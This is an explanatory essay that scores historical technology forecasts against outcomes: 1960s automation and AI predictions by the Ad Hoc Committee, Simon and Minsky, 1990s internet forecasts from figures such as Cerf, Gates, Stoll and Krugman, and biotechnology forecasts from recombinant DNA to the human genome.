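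The committee used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. It argued that cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. But because most people get their income from jobs, displaced workers would no longer be able to buy what the machines made. Firms would then produce less and lay off more workers, while welfare payments replaced only part of the lost income. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and income had become "the main brake" on production, and that government should guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right".

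The committee supported this with recent statistics. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. Unemployment had been at least 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and the committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official figure. Of the 4.3 million jobs created from 1957 to 1962, it attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It also relied on a politician for its view of the technology, quoting Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma.

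For the transition, the committee proposed training 100,000 extra teachers a year and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. Two signatories, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, thought this would not solve the problem because machines would take the new conventional jobs as well.

### The automation commission's answer

By the time the White House replied in April, Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy. Daniel Bell, a sociologist who became a member, attacked the memorandum in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, before the commission reported. He wrote that no major American industry had a fully automated process, ten years after computers came into use. A Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries had found only fourteen that could use computers to control production in the coming decade, and eight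 of those were already highly mechanised. A survey of 1.3 million employees of the federal government, a heavy user of computers, found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them over three years, most of whom had moved to other jobs at the same level.

Bell also argued that faster productivity growth since the war came largely from farming. In manufacturing, output per hour had risen by about 2.5% a year, not much above the long-run rate of 2% for the whole private economy. He blamed unemployment on economic growth that was too slow to keep up with new workers and rising productivity.

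The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reached much the same view in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission rejected the idea that a "glut of productivity" would soon make paid work obsolete. It also rejected complacency, since output per hour growing at 3% a year would double in about 24 years, roughly half a working life.

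The commission calculated that to keep the unemployment rate from rising, output had to grow each year by at least the growth in productivity plus the growth in the labour force, minus any fall in average working hours. For the following decade that meant growth of more than 4% a year. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by 2.4% a year, and another 0.4 percentage points would have stopped unemployment from rising. The commission therefore blamed "passive public policy" rather than the pace of technology.

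Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that growth was creating no jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. But in 1965, after the 1964 tax cut had increased demand, the unemployment rate for people with no more than eight years of schooling fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely moved. If machines had made the least educated unemployable, the extra demand should not have helped them most.

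The two groups were closer on policy. The commission recommended that government employ people who could not find other work and provide a minimum income for families. Its members from organised labour complained that the report lacked urgency.

### What happened to jobs

Unemployment was about 5% in August 1964 and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The table compares the memorandum's main testable claims with official figures for the rest of the decade.

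| The committee's claim in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Private employers will create no significant number of jobs "in coming years", if automation spreads through services as expected | They added more than nine million between 1964 and 1969 |
| Raising demand enough to employ everyone will get harder each year | Unemployment averaged 5.2% in 1964 and 3.5% in 1969 |
| Black unemployment will not fall substantially | The non-white rate fell from nearly 10% to about 6.5%, but stayed at twice the white rate |
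| More and more people will give up looking for work | The share of adults in the labour force rose |
| Productivity growth will speed up | It slowed in the late 1960s and more sharply after 1973 |

The Vietnam War complicates the test. The committee had said that military spending was holding unemployment down, and the commission accepted that the war would reduce it further. But unemployment had already fallen to about 4% by the end of 1965, before war spending peaked, and private employment kept growing after the war. The productivity figures are the strongest evidence against the committee. If machines had been replacing workers on the scale it described, output per hour should have risen much faster than it did.

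The commission's own long-range projection was fairly good. It expected employment to rise from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975, and the actual figure was about 86 million. This was partly luck, because the projection assumed 3% unemployment and a recession pushed the rate to 8.5% in 1975, but the labour force was larger than expected, which made up much of the difference.

### Simon's and Minsky's deadlines

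Researchers trying to build thinking machines made bolder claims about them than the committee did. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon announced "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and said their abilities would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) remarks on how much change such well-informed men expected in about ten years. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years later. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within the same decade, which happened decades late.

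Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to a 1960 essay, which would move the deadline to 1980. The forecast failed on either date, since no general-purpose machine could do arbitrary human work by 1985 (AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon*).

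Muehlhauser also found that the sentence is less sweeping in context. Simon was describing what would be technically possible. He expected people to keep most of the jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest, and he listed work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that this part of the essay had held up remarkably well.

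Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a little more careful in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing it, though "may" makes the forecast hard to fault. He was firmer in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell in the 1990s, and neither prediction had come true by then.

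Marvin Minsky probably never made his most quoted prediction. In 1970 a *Life* article by Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which called the robot Shakey "Shaky" and the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". A Stanford researcher whom Darrach interviewed also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

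Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field of machine intelligence, 27% expected it to reach adult human level within 20 years, while 42% thought that would take more than 50. Journalists could be cautious too. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) wrote of the "colossal job" still facing researchers. The article appeared in *Fortune*, the magazine behind the over-optimistic 1955 panel.

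### Who said too much and who too little

| Forecaster | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartree, about 1950 (domain expert) | Demand for computers | Far too low |
| Olsen, 1977 and 1982 (interested insider) | Demand for home computers | Too low |
| Gates, 1981 (interested insider) | How long 640K would last | Too long |
| Simon and Minsky, 1957–67 (domain experts) | When machines would match people | Decades too early |
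| Simon, 1960 (domain expert) | Division of work between people and machines | Largely right |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 (mostly non-specialists) | Imminent loss of jobs | Far too much |
| National Commission, 1966 (mixed) | Employment in 1975 | Slightly too high |

These well-known cases are not a fair sample, but their errors differ by subject. Technical knowledge did not stop people from underestimating demand, perhaps because early computers were so large and expensive that few buyers seemed likely. It also did not help the AI pioneers predict when advances would come. Knowledge of how labour markets work was more useful than technical knowledge for predicting effects on jobs.

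Simon had both kinds of knowledge, since he was also an economist and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative, as Bell reported in The New York Review of Books. He was wrong about when machines would be able to do any human job, but this had little effect on the accuracy of his employment forecast, which depended on relative costs and demand. The committee treated the two questions as one, assuming that once machines could do a job, the worker would have no other work to move to.

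Simon also overestimated how fast incomes would grow. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he answered Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the memorandum. Simon expected average family income to reach $14,000 by 1986 and $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) reports that Heilbroner had asked what would happen if growth continued at that pace and families ran out of things to buy. Simon replied that people would find sensible ways to spend the money. After inflation, the average in 2006 was only about half of Simon's figure, so neither man's view of such abundance was tested.

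### Was the memorandum right but early?

Some readers think the committee's only mistake was timing. On the memorandum's fiftieth anniversary, Work's New Age (2014) argued that mass unemployment might arrive later and that there was no good reason to expect full employment "any time this century". American unemployment was then just under 6%. It fell to 3.5% in 2019 and 3.4% in 2023, rates that most economists would call full employment.

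A reviewer of the commission's report made a better case in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, and their numbers had risen since counts began. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have projected further growth. Then cars, trucks and tractors became better and cheaper than horses at almost everything, and no amount of government spending could have kept horses employed. The reviewer argued that the same thing could happen to people who live by selling their labour, and that the real issue would then be how to share income between workers and the owners of machines.

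The horse argument is a sound objection to the view that mass technological unemployment is impossible. The commission did not take that view, because Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead. The argument also includes no date, so it cannot show that the committee was right about the 1960s.

The signatories wrote that they were not describing a society that might exist "in three or four generations", and that joblessness and inadequate incomes "confront us now". At 25 years to a generation, three or four generations would have put the change between 2039 and 2064, so anyone who now expects the memorandum to come true in the 2040s is using a timescale that the committee rejected. The committee also blamed machines for the unemployment of 1964. The response to the tax cut suggests that this diagnosis was wrong, and mass unemployment later this century would not make it right.

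The memorandum was still arguably right in part. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had or were looking for a job fell from about 97% in the mid-1960s to about 89% in recent years, though automation is only one of the suggested causes, and women's entry into work more than offset the decline for decades. The proposal for a guaranteed income did not depend entirely on the forecast, since the commission recommended something similar without it, but the plan for government agencies to manage a transition to a society where "non-employment" was normal did. About 70 million people in the United States had jobs when the committee proposed that plan, and more than twice as many did sixty years later.

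## Predictions about the internet in the 1990s

In 1993 the internet had about 14 million users worldwide, mostly in universities and research institutions, according to Quartz. That year Marc Andreessen and his colleagues at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a program that let ordinary people browse the World Wide Web by clicking on words and pictures. Politicians, media executives and columnists were soon predicting how an "information superhighway" would change television, shopping and government. Many correctly predicted that something important was coming, but they disagreed about whether it would be the internet.

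### Collecting the predictions

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor there, and 65 undergraduates gathered them in 2003 from the media of the period. The collection is a better sample than an anthology of blunders because its compilers were not looking only for mistakes. But it covers only what journalists and publishers chose to print, and many entries are too vague to score. Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* consists mostly of aphorisms, such as the 1994 warning that "telethugs will reach out and punch someone".

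A year earlier, Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* had catalogued 244 predictions that the press reported between 1993 and 1995, using a method that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had applied to 186 old predictions about the telephone. For each statement they recorded who made it, its subject, and whether it foresaw a use of the network, a change in society, or both. They did not grade the predictions, because the wording of most made them impossible to measure, and few speakers gave a date more exact than "in the years ahead".

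Book and Frontani also tried to sort the forecasters into academics, industry experts, engineers and journalists, but gave up because most people belonged to more than one group. So their study can't show whether specialists did better than others. They found that most of the doubters were journalists, and concluded that the best-known doubts were wrong. A 1993 *Washington Post* editorial, for example, suggested that any transformation was "many years, and perhaps decades, away".

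The few forecasts with numbers are easier to check. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5% of retail purchases to happen online by the end of the decade, a deliberately low estimate. Online purchases made up about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and did not reach 5% until the early 2010s.

### Cerf, Negroponte and Metcalfe

Two well-known specialists forecast the number of internet users. Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, predicted in 1994 that there would be 300 million by the end of the decade. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), guessed one billion by 2000. Quartz puts the number in 2000 at about 361 million. The table also shows two simple baselines, one assuming that nothing changed after 1993 and the other that the number of users doubled every year.

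| Forecast for 2000 | Users | Against 361 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cerf, 1994 | 300 million | 17% too low |
| Negroponte, mid-1990s | 1 billion | 2.8 times too high |
| No change since 1993 | 14 million | 26 times too low |
| Doubling every year since 1993 | 1.8 billion | 5 times too high |

Cerf's forecast was correct to within the uncertainty of the count. If "the end of the decade" means December 1999, the total was a little below 300 million and his forecast was slightly too high. Both men beat the baselines, Cerf by a wide margin because he expected growth to continue but slow down. Growth averaged about 60% a year. The world reached a billion users in about 2005, five years later than Negroponte predicted.

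Cerf had been less accurate two years earlier. In 1992 he predicted 100 million American users by the end of the decade, which was about right, but only "tens of millions more" abroad, where the real number was more than 200 million.

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks, made the worst forecast of the three. In a 1995 column for *InfoWorld*, he predicted that the internet would go "spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". There were serious failures in 1996, including a 19-hour outage at America Online, but the network as a whole kept running and growing. Tait (2016), in *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet*, describes how Metcalfe blended a copy of the column with water at a web conference in 1997 and ate it with a spoon. His forecast could be clearly judged wrong because it gave a deadline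 and named an event that everyone would notice.

### Gore and Gingrich

Al Gore, vice president from 1993, told readers of the *Washington Post* that the impact of merging computers and communications would "rival that of the replacement of muscle power by machines". He took the comparison from engineers writing in *Scientific American*. The prediction cannot be scored because it has no date or measure of impact, though few people would now call it foolish.

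In another, more specific statement in Book and Frontani's collection, Gore expected the federal government to support the network at first, after which user fees would make it a private business that grew exponentially and could eventually reach people's homes. He was right. Federal funding ended in 1995, commercial providers took over, and there were about 26 times as many users in 2000 as in 1993. But Gore was partly describing his own policy. As a senator he had sponsored the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, and the Illinois team wrote Mosaic with federal money. He therefore deserves less credit for the forecast than someone who had no influence over the outcome.

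Shortly before becoming Speaker of the House in January 1995, Newt Gingrich promised that citizens would receive congressional documents at the same moment as the best-paid lobbyists. Congress began publishing its bills online that January, so the promise came true for official documents, though lobbyists still often see drafts first. He also suggested a tax credit to help poor people buy laptops, but that was a proposal, not a forecast.

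### Interactive television

Media executives were insiders who invested large sums in their forecasts. John Malone ran Tele-Communications Inc. (TCI), the largest American cable company, and had a doctorate in engineering. In December 1992 he announced that digital compression would fit ten channels into the space of one, so a system with 50 channels could carry 500. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No. 1 Cable Operator Will Switch to Digital* (1992), TCI planned to start the service for a million subscribers in January 1994 and to add home shopping, games and educational programmes later. TCI said it would offer more than 500 channels only if there was enough demand.

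Malone's start date for digital cable was wrong by nearly three years, since TCI first sold it to customers in late 1996. He also told the Los Angeles Times for *TV Till You Drop* (1993) that his cables would carry interactive video, telephone and wireless phone services by the end of the decade. By 2000 cable companies were selling fast internet access and, in some cities, telephone service, but interactive video had barely started. Cable systems with hundreds of channels became common in the following decade.

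Gerald Levin, the head of Time Warner, promised that the company's Full Service Network, a trial for about 4,000 homes in Orlando, Florida, would provide "unprecedented access to information and entertainment". Subscribers would use a remote control to order films, shop, play games and buy pizza. The trial was due to start in April 1994, but the Los Angeles Times' *Time Warner Delays Information Superhighway Test* (1994) reported that Time Warner had postponed it because the software and set-top boxes were harder to make than expected. Levin demonstrated the system to the press that December.

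Tom Feige, who ran the Full Service Network, planned to bring it to 85% of Time Warner's 9 million cable subscribers by 1998, according to a *Wired* article in Elon University's database. Instead, Time Warner announced in 1997 that it was closing the trial. *Time*, which Time Warner owned, suggested that the network "may have been the most expensive pizza-delivery system ever invented". Levin's forecast was wrong about the network.

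The executives were mostly right about what people would do with a two-way digital connection. Malone talked about leaving a video message for Grandma and about children playing video games with a friend up the street. Levin's subscribers could choose a film and watch it immediately. All of this is now ordinary. In April 1993, Malone said there would "barely be an industry in the country" that the technology didn't affect (Los Angeles Times, 1993), which was a good forecast of its importance.

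They were wrong about the form. They expected people to use a television and a remote control, but early users went online with personal computers, which many households had already bought for other reasons. They also expected a cable company to own the network and choose the services on it. On the internet, anyone could open a shop or publish a page without asking the company that owned the wires, so thousands of businesses paid to develop and test new services. In Orlando, Time Warner had to build or negotiate for each attractive service it wanted.

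The two systems also divided the costs differently. In 1995 the market research firm Forrester estimated that interactive television like Orlando's would cost the companies at least $1,700 per home and take 10 to 15 years to pay back, according to *Wired*'s summary in Elon University's database. At that price, Feige's plan for 85% of the company's subscribers would have cost about $13 billion. Forrester correctly concluded that the real market for interactive services at home would be "the PC and the Net". Pool had found that the best telephone forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and Forrester did the same. In 1993 the telecommunications analyst Gary Arlen had pointed out that consumers had only so much time and money to spend in front of the television.

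In TelevisionWeek's *Evolution of the Industry* (2003), Malone said he had been wrong about the order in which cable services would develop. He had expected many channels first, then interactive services through the television box, and then high-speed data. Instead, the data business grew so strong that interactive television went "on the back burner". He gave this account ten years later, but TCI's investments support it, since the company had also started @Home, an internet service that ran over cable. The fibre-optic backbone used in Levin's network also proved useful. In Lightwave's *Time Warner delivers full-service video network*, Levin said Time Warner was installing the same backbone in its cable systems across the country, and those systems went on to sell internet access.

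How much the error mattered depended on the decision. A city deciding whether to let a company lay fibre under its streets only needed to know that people would want fast two-way connections. An investor in set-top boxes also needed to know which machine people would use and who would control the network. That investor could correctly forecast the technology's importance and still lose money.

### Gates and the information highway

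Bill Gates made a similar mistake in *The Road Ahead* (November 1995), written with two co-authors. He wrote that many people confused the "information highway" with the internet or with 500 channels of television, and that neither was the highway. *The thoughts of Chairman Bill* (Cohen, 1995) quotes his prediction that the internet would eventually be "subsumed within the real information highway", a network combining the best features of the telephone and cable systems. Instead, telephone calls, films and television moved onto the internet. Gates also backed Asynchronous Transfer Mode to carry the traffic. Telephone companies used it, but the internet's own protocols became dominant.

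The uses Bill Gates predicted in *The Road Ahead* (1995) were much more accurate. He described a "wallet PC", a pocket-sized computer for messages, maps, photographs, payments and games, twelve years before the iPhone. He also expected people to be able to watch any film or programme at any time. He was wrong about some details, such as his prediction that advertisers would pay people a nickel or a dollar to look at an advertisement. Most online services now show advertisements in exchange for free use. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) found that most of the book's misses were about human behaviour, not technology. People can watch by video as a florist arranges their flowers, for example, but few want to.

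Gates gave dates in *The Road Ahead*, which makes it easier to assess than most. According to Elon University's extract, he expected the first signs of the information highway in the United States by the millennium, "widespread effects" within a decade, and almost everything in the book to be broadly available in developed countries within 20 years. If the highway means any fast digital network, he was right on the first two dates and mostly right on the third. He was wrong if it means a separate network that would absorb the internet. Gates said in 2020 that he had been too optimistic about some things, while others had happened faster than he imagined. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"* gives digital agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, as an example of his over-optimism.

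Gates already knew better when the book appeared. In May 1995 he had sent Microsoft's executives a memo that called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC. He wrote that he had "gone through several stages of increasing my views of its importance" (The 1995 Blog, *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo*, 2020). The memo is a good example of the accurate private judgement that Luu credited to Microsoft's leaders. But Gates also expressed this view publicly, calling the internet a "tidal wave" in a newspaper column that year. The book probably understated the internet's importance because he and his co-authors could not rewrite it in time. For the 1996 paperback they revisited every sentence and added 20,000 words.

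The hardback and the paperback therefore contain different forecasts, and anyone who credits Gates with predicting the internet's central role needs to specify the edition. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th* describes the memo as Microsoft's response to having underestimated the internet.

### Stoll's essay and Krugman's fax machine

Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman are famous for underestimating the internet. Stoll was an astronomer who had written a bestseller about catching a hacker, and he had been online for two decades. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, he answered Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet with "Uh, sure." He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a good teacher, and no computer network would change how government works. He thought online shopping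 lacked a trustworthy way to pay and, above all, salespeople.

In his 1995 *Newsweek* essay, Clifford Stoll was wrong about online shopping, books and newspapers. *Newsweek* ended its own print edition at the end of 2012, then revived it in 2014. He was right that CD-ROMs would not replace teachers, but his claim that no computer network would change how government works is too vague to score. Some of his complaints have held up well, such as his description of the internet as a "wasteland of unfiltered data" and his remark that when almost everyone shouts, few people listen. His doubt that working from home would replace the office also held up for 25 years, until the pandemic.

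Stoll's main error was to treat the internet's defects in 1995 as permanent. He described spending 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar among hundreds of useless files, a problem that better search engines solved within a few years. Quartz argues that the successful forecasters of the period understood the technology well enough to work out what it would make possible. That doesn't easily explain the errors of Stoll and Metcalfe, who both knew networks well.

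Later writers have made Stoll's essay sound worse than it was. According to The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, he predicted that the internet would die after 1996, but the essay, which the site reprints in full, contains no such forecast. In a 2010 comment reproduced in Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*, Stoll wrote "Wrong? Yep." and explained that he had been arguing against people who thought the internet would solve every problem.

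Krugman (1998) argued in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the magazine *Red Herring*, that people overestimate technological progress. He was then an economist at MIT and won the Nobel Prize in 2008. His main evidence was Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations for the year 2000, about a third of which had happened by his count. He then added predictions of his own.

| Krugman's prediction, June 1998 | What happened | Verdict |
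|---|---|---|
| Productivity "will drop sharply this year" | Its growth sped up to about 3% | Wrong |
| Inflation will probably exceed 3% in 1999 | It averaged 2.2% | Wrong |
| American triumphalism will fade within two or three years | Technology shares crashed in 2000 and a recession followed in 2001 | Unscoreable |
| The internet's growth will slow drastically | The number of users rose about fivefold by 2005 | Wrong |
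| By about 2005 it will be clear that the internet has affected the economy no more than the fax machine | Economists still argue about the size of the effect | Disputed, probably wrong |
| Jobs for IT specialists will start to fall, and "information economy" will sound silly in ten years | They fell after 2001, but there were more in 2008 than in 1998 | Wrong |
| A 1970s-style shortage of raw materials will come within 20 years | Oil and food prices soared in 2007–08 | Right |

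Two of the misses were about productivity and inflation, subjects on which Krugman was an expert. He expected the internet's growth to slow for a social reason. Metcalfe's law holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users, but Krugman argued that this didn't matter because "most people have nothing to say to each other". Email, social media and messaging have since shown that most people do want to talk to each other.

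When people quoted the fax machine line against him, Krugman at first misidentified its source. He told Business Insider in 2013 that it came from a playful article for *The New York Times Magazine*'s centenary, which he had written as though looking back from 2098. Snopes found that this article appeared in 1996 and did not mention fax machines. Asked about the discrepancy, Krugman said that he did not remember the *Red Herring* column and must have "tossed it off quickly" while concentrating on the Asian financial crisis. He said he had been trying to be provocative and had got it wrong.

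Twenty-five years after the column, Krugman again conceded that he had been wrong about the internet "petering out", but defended part of the economic claim. He accepted that information technology had raised productivity growth between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but called the gain modest and short-lived. He then looked at growth over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the internet arrived, either in output per hour or in total factor productivity, which measures output against all inputs and not only labour. Official figures miss many free online services, but he argued that they also missed earlier gains, such as the fall in infant mortality from better sanitation.

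This is a reasonable case that the internet did less for measured growth than its promoters expected. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* likewise separates his failed forecast about growth from his more interesting one about the economy. But Krugman had changed the comparison, from the fax machine in 1998 to the great inventions before 1940 and the spread of washing machines 25 years later. The internet could have done much less than electricity and still far more than the fax. Even the modest gain he accepted is larger than anything economists have credited to fax machines, though the internet was responsible for only part of it.

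### What later experts expected of 2020

Elon University and the Pew Research Center later asked internet experts directly about life in 2020, in four rounds between 2005 and 2011. The experts mostly said whether they agreed with a written statement. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the topics in *Predicting the Internet*. The table covers the seven with clear majorities or near-even splits. On the eighth, virtual and augmented reality, adoption was slower than some experts had expected.

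| Statement about 2020 | Experts' answer | Situation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people more intelligent | 81% agreed | Disputed, with no accepted measure |
| It has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Change was slower than expected |
| Anyone, anywhere can get very cheap mobile access | 56% agreed | About two in five people were offline |
| Few lines divide work from private time, "and that's OK" | 56% agreed | Right about the lines, disputed about the "OK" |
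| Technology firms protect users from governments | 51% agreed | Some did, while others helped governments watch people |
| English online has displaced some other languages | 57% disagreed | They were right, as people mostly used their own languages |
| The internet has made people much more tolerant | 56% disagreed | They were probably right |

The experts were most accurate when they rejected a sweeping claim and least accurate when most of them accepted one. Doubting every dramatic statement would have worked about as well, though seven questions are too few to prove much. The respondents were also volunteers, and different people answered in different rounds. The percentages show how many respondents agreed with a statement, not how likely they thought it was. If 56% agreed, each of them might have been nearly certain or only slightly inclined to believe it.

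Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued in 2009 that the internet would make people smarter, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. He and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a way to find information, but people mainly used it to interact with each other. Peter Rinearson, who wrote *The Road Ahead* with Gates, made a similar admission to GeekWire. He said they had been excited that anyone would be able to reach an audience and had not thought enough about how that might do harm.

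## Predictions about biotechnology, from gene splicing to the human genome

Public figures who predict the effects of biotechnology usually promise cures or warn of disasters. Both kinds of prediction go back to the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into the DNA of another, usually a bacterium that would then copy it. They called the product recombinant DNA.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

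The first warnings about gene splicing came from the scientists doing it. In 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist and pioneer of the technique, and several colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on rules. They judged some experiments too dangerous for any laboratory at the time. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious and less likely than they suspected, so precautions should start strict and change as evidence came in.

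The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the rules into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and released them on 23 June 1976. That day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a car park. In his press release for the hearing, he warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. He added that a tiny microbe could be as destructive as "a full scale monster". He said only that this "may" happen, so his warning can't be scored as right or wrong. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearing, he tells the Harvard delegation that most people in the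 room, including himself, are laypeople who "don't understand your alphabet".

Specialists disagreed about the research. The Harvard biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it, while his colleague Matthew Meselson supported it. Berg (1976) wrote to Vellucci and the council on 2 July that there was "little doubt" the work would eventually bring far-reaching benefits to medicine.

The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a review board to study the hazards. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, none of the board's nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health. *One city's concern*, a February 1977 newspaper report, lists members including a doctor, a secretary, an engineer, an academic who taught urban planning, local activists and a former mayor.

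In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that Wald and Meselson both praised the board's work. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then voted for the ordinance based on the board's recommendations, making the vote unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge went further than the NIH by requiring safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research.

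When people in New England later reported seeing a tall, hairy creature and another with orange eyes, Vellucci suggested that recombinant DNA might be responsible, according to Gizmodo.

Researchers soon found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not settle in a healthy human gut, and that adding a bit of foreign DNA did not make it infectious. Some scientists who had raised the alarm called their earlier fears exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Berg's forecast came true fairly quickly. Patients have been injecting human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria since 1982, and Cambridge became one of the world's main biotechnology centres. The scientists at Asilomar had also overestimated the danger, but they had said they might be doing so and had planned for it.

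### The genome announcement of June 2000

On 26 June 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair announced the first survey of the human genome, the complete set of human DNA. They spoke alongside Francis Collins, who led the international public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome separately. Clinton expected genome science to "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", according to The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). Blair thought the implications would far surpass those of the discovery of antibiotics. Clinton also joked that Blair's baby son had just gained about 25 years of life expectancy, while life expectancy for British boys has since risen by about three years.

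Collins was more careful at the ceremony, giving no dates for cures and calling the day "the end of the beginning". But at a news conference that day, he predicted genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years later, according to a 2010 *New York Times* article. In the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2001, he and the geneticist Victor McKusick gave more detailed forecasts for 2010 and 2020.

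| Forecast | Who | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly error-free sequence before the double helix's 50th anniversary in April 2003 | Clinton | Right, though the last 8% took until 2022 |
| Doctors will increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer through their genetic roots "in coming years" | Clinton | Wrong so far, except for some cancers |
| "Massive advances" in treating cancer and hereditary diseases | Blair | Right for some diseases, mostly after 10–20 years |
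| Predictive tests for up to a dozen common conditions by 2010 | Collins and McKusick | Tests were on sale but had little medical value |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and Alzheimer's by 2020 | Collins and McKusick | Mostly wrong |
| "At least the potential" to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes" | Venter | About 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year |

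The forecast Clinton got right repeated the project's own schedule. He also rightly pointed to drugs already in trials for leukaemia and breast cancer, and the leukaemia drug later gave many patients a nearly normal lifespan. But scientists had found that drug's target long before anyone sequenced the genome.

The forecast about predictive tests was literally correct, since companies were selling tests for more than a dozen conditions by 2010, but it was less clear that the tests helped. That year, researchers published a study of about 19,000 American women followed for 12 years. They combined 101 gene variants linked to heart disease into a risk score and found that it did not improve on predictions doctors could already make from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar factors.

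Collins, by then director of the NIH, reviewed the decade in *Nature* in April 2010. He listed advances including new drugs for some cancers and tests that predicted how patients would respond to more than a dozen medicines. But he judged the effect on clinical medicine to be modest and accepted that the project had not yet directly changed most people's health care. He attributed this to people's tendency to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do later.

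His prediction has partly come true. In late 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, for two inherited blood disorders. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare and often fatal liver disease using a gene-editing drug they had designed for his mutation in about six months. Cancer specialists routinely sequence tumours to choose drugs, and in 2025 the health service in England announced a plan to sequence every newborn's genome within ten years. But the best drugs for Alzheimer's slow the decline only modestly, no treatment stops Parkinson's, and doctors still treat most patients without looking at their genomes.

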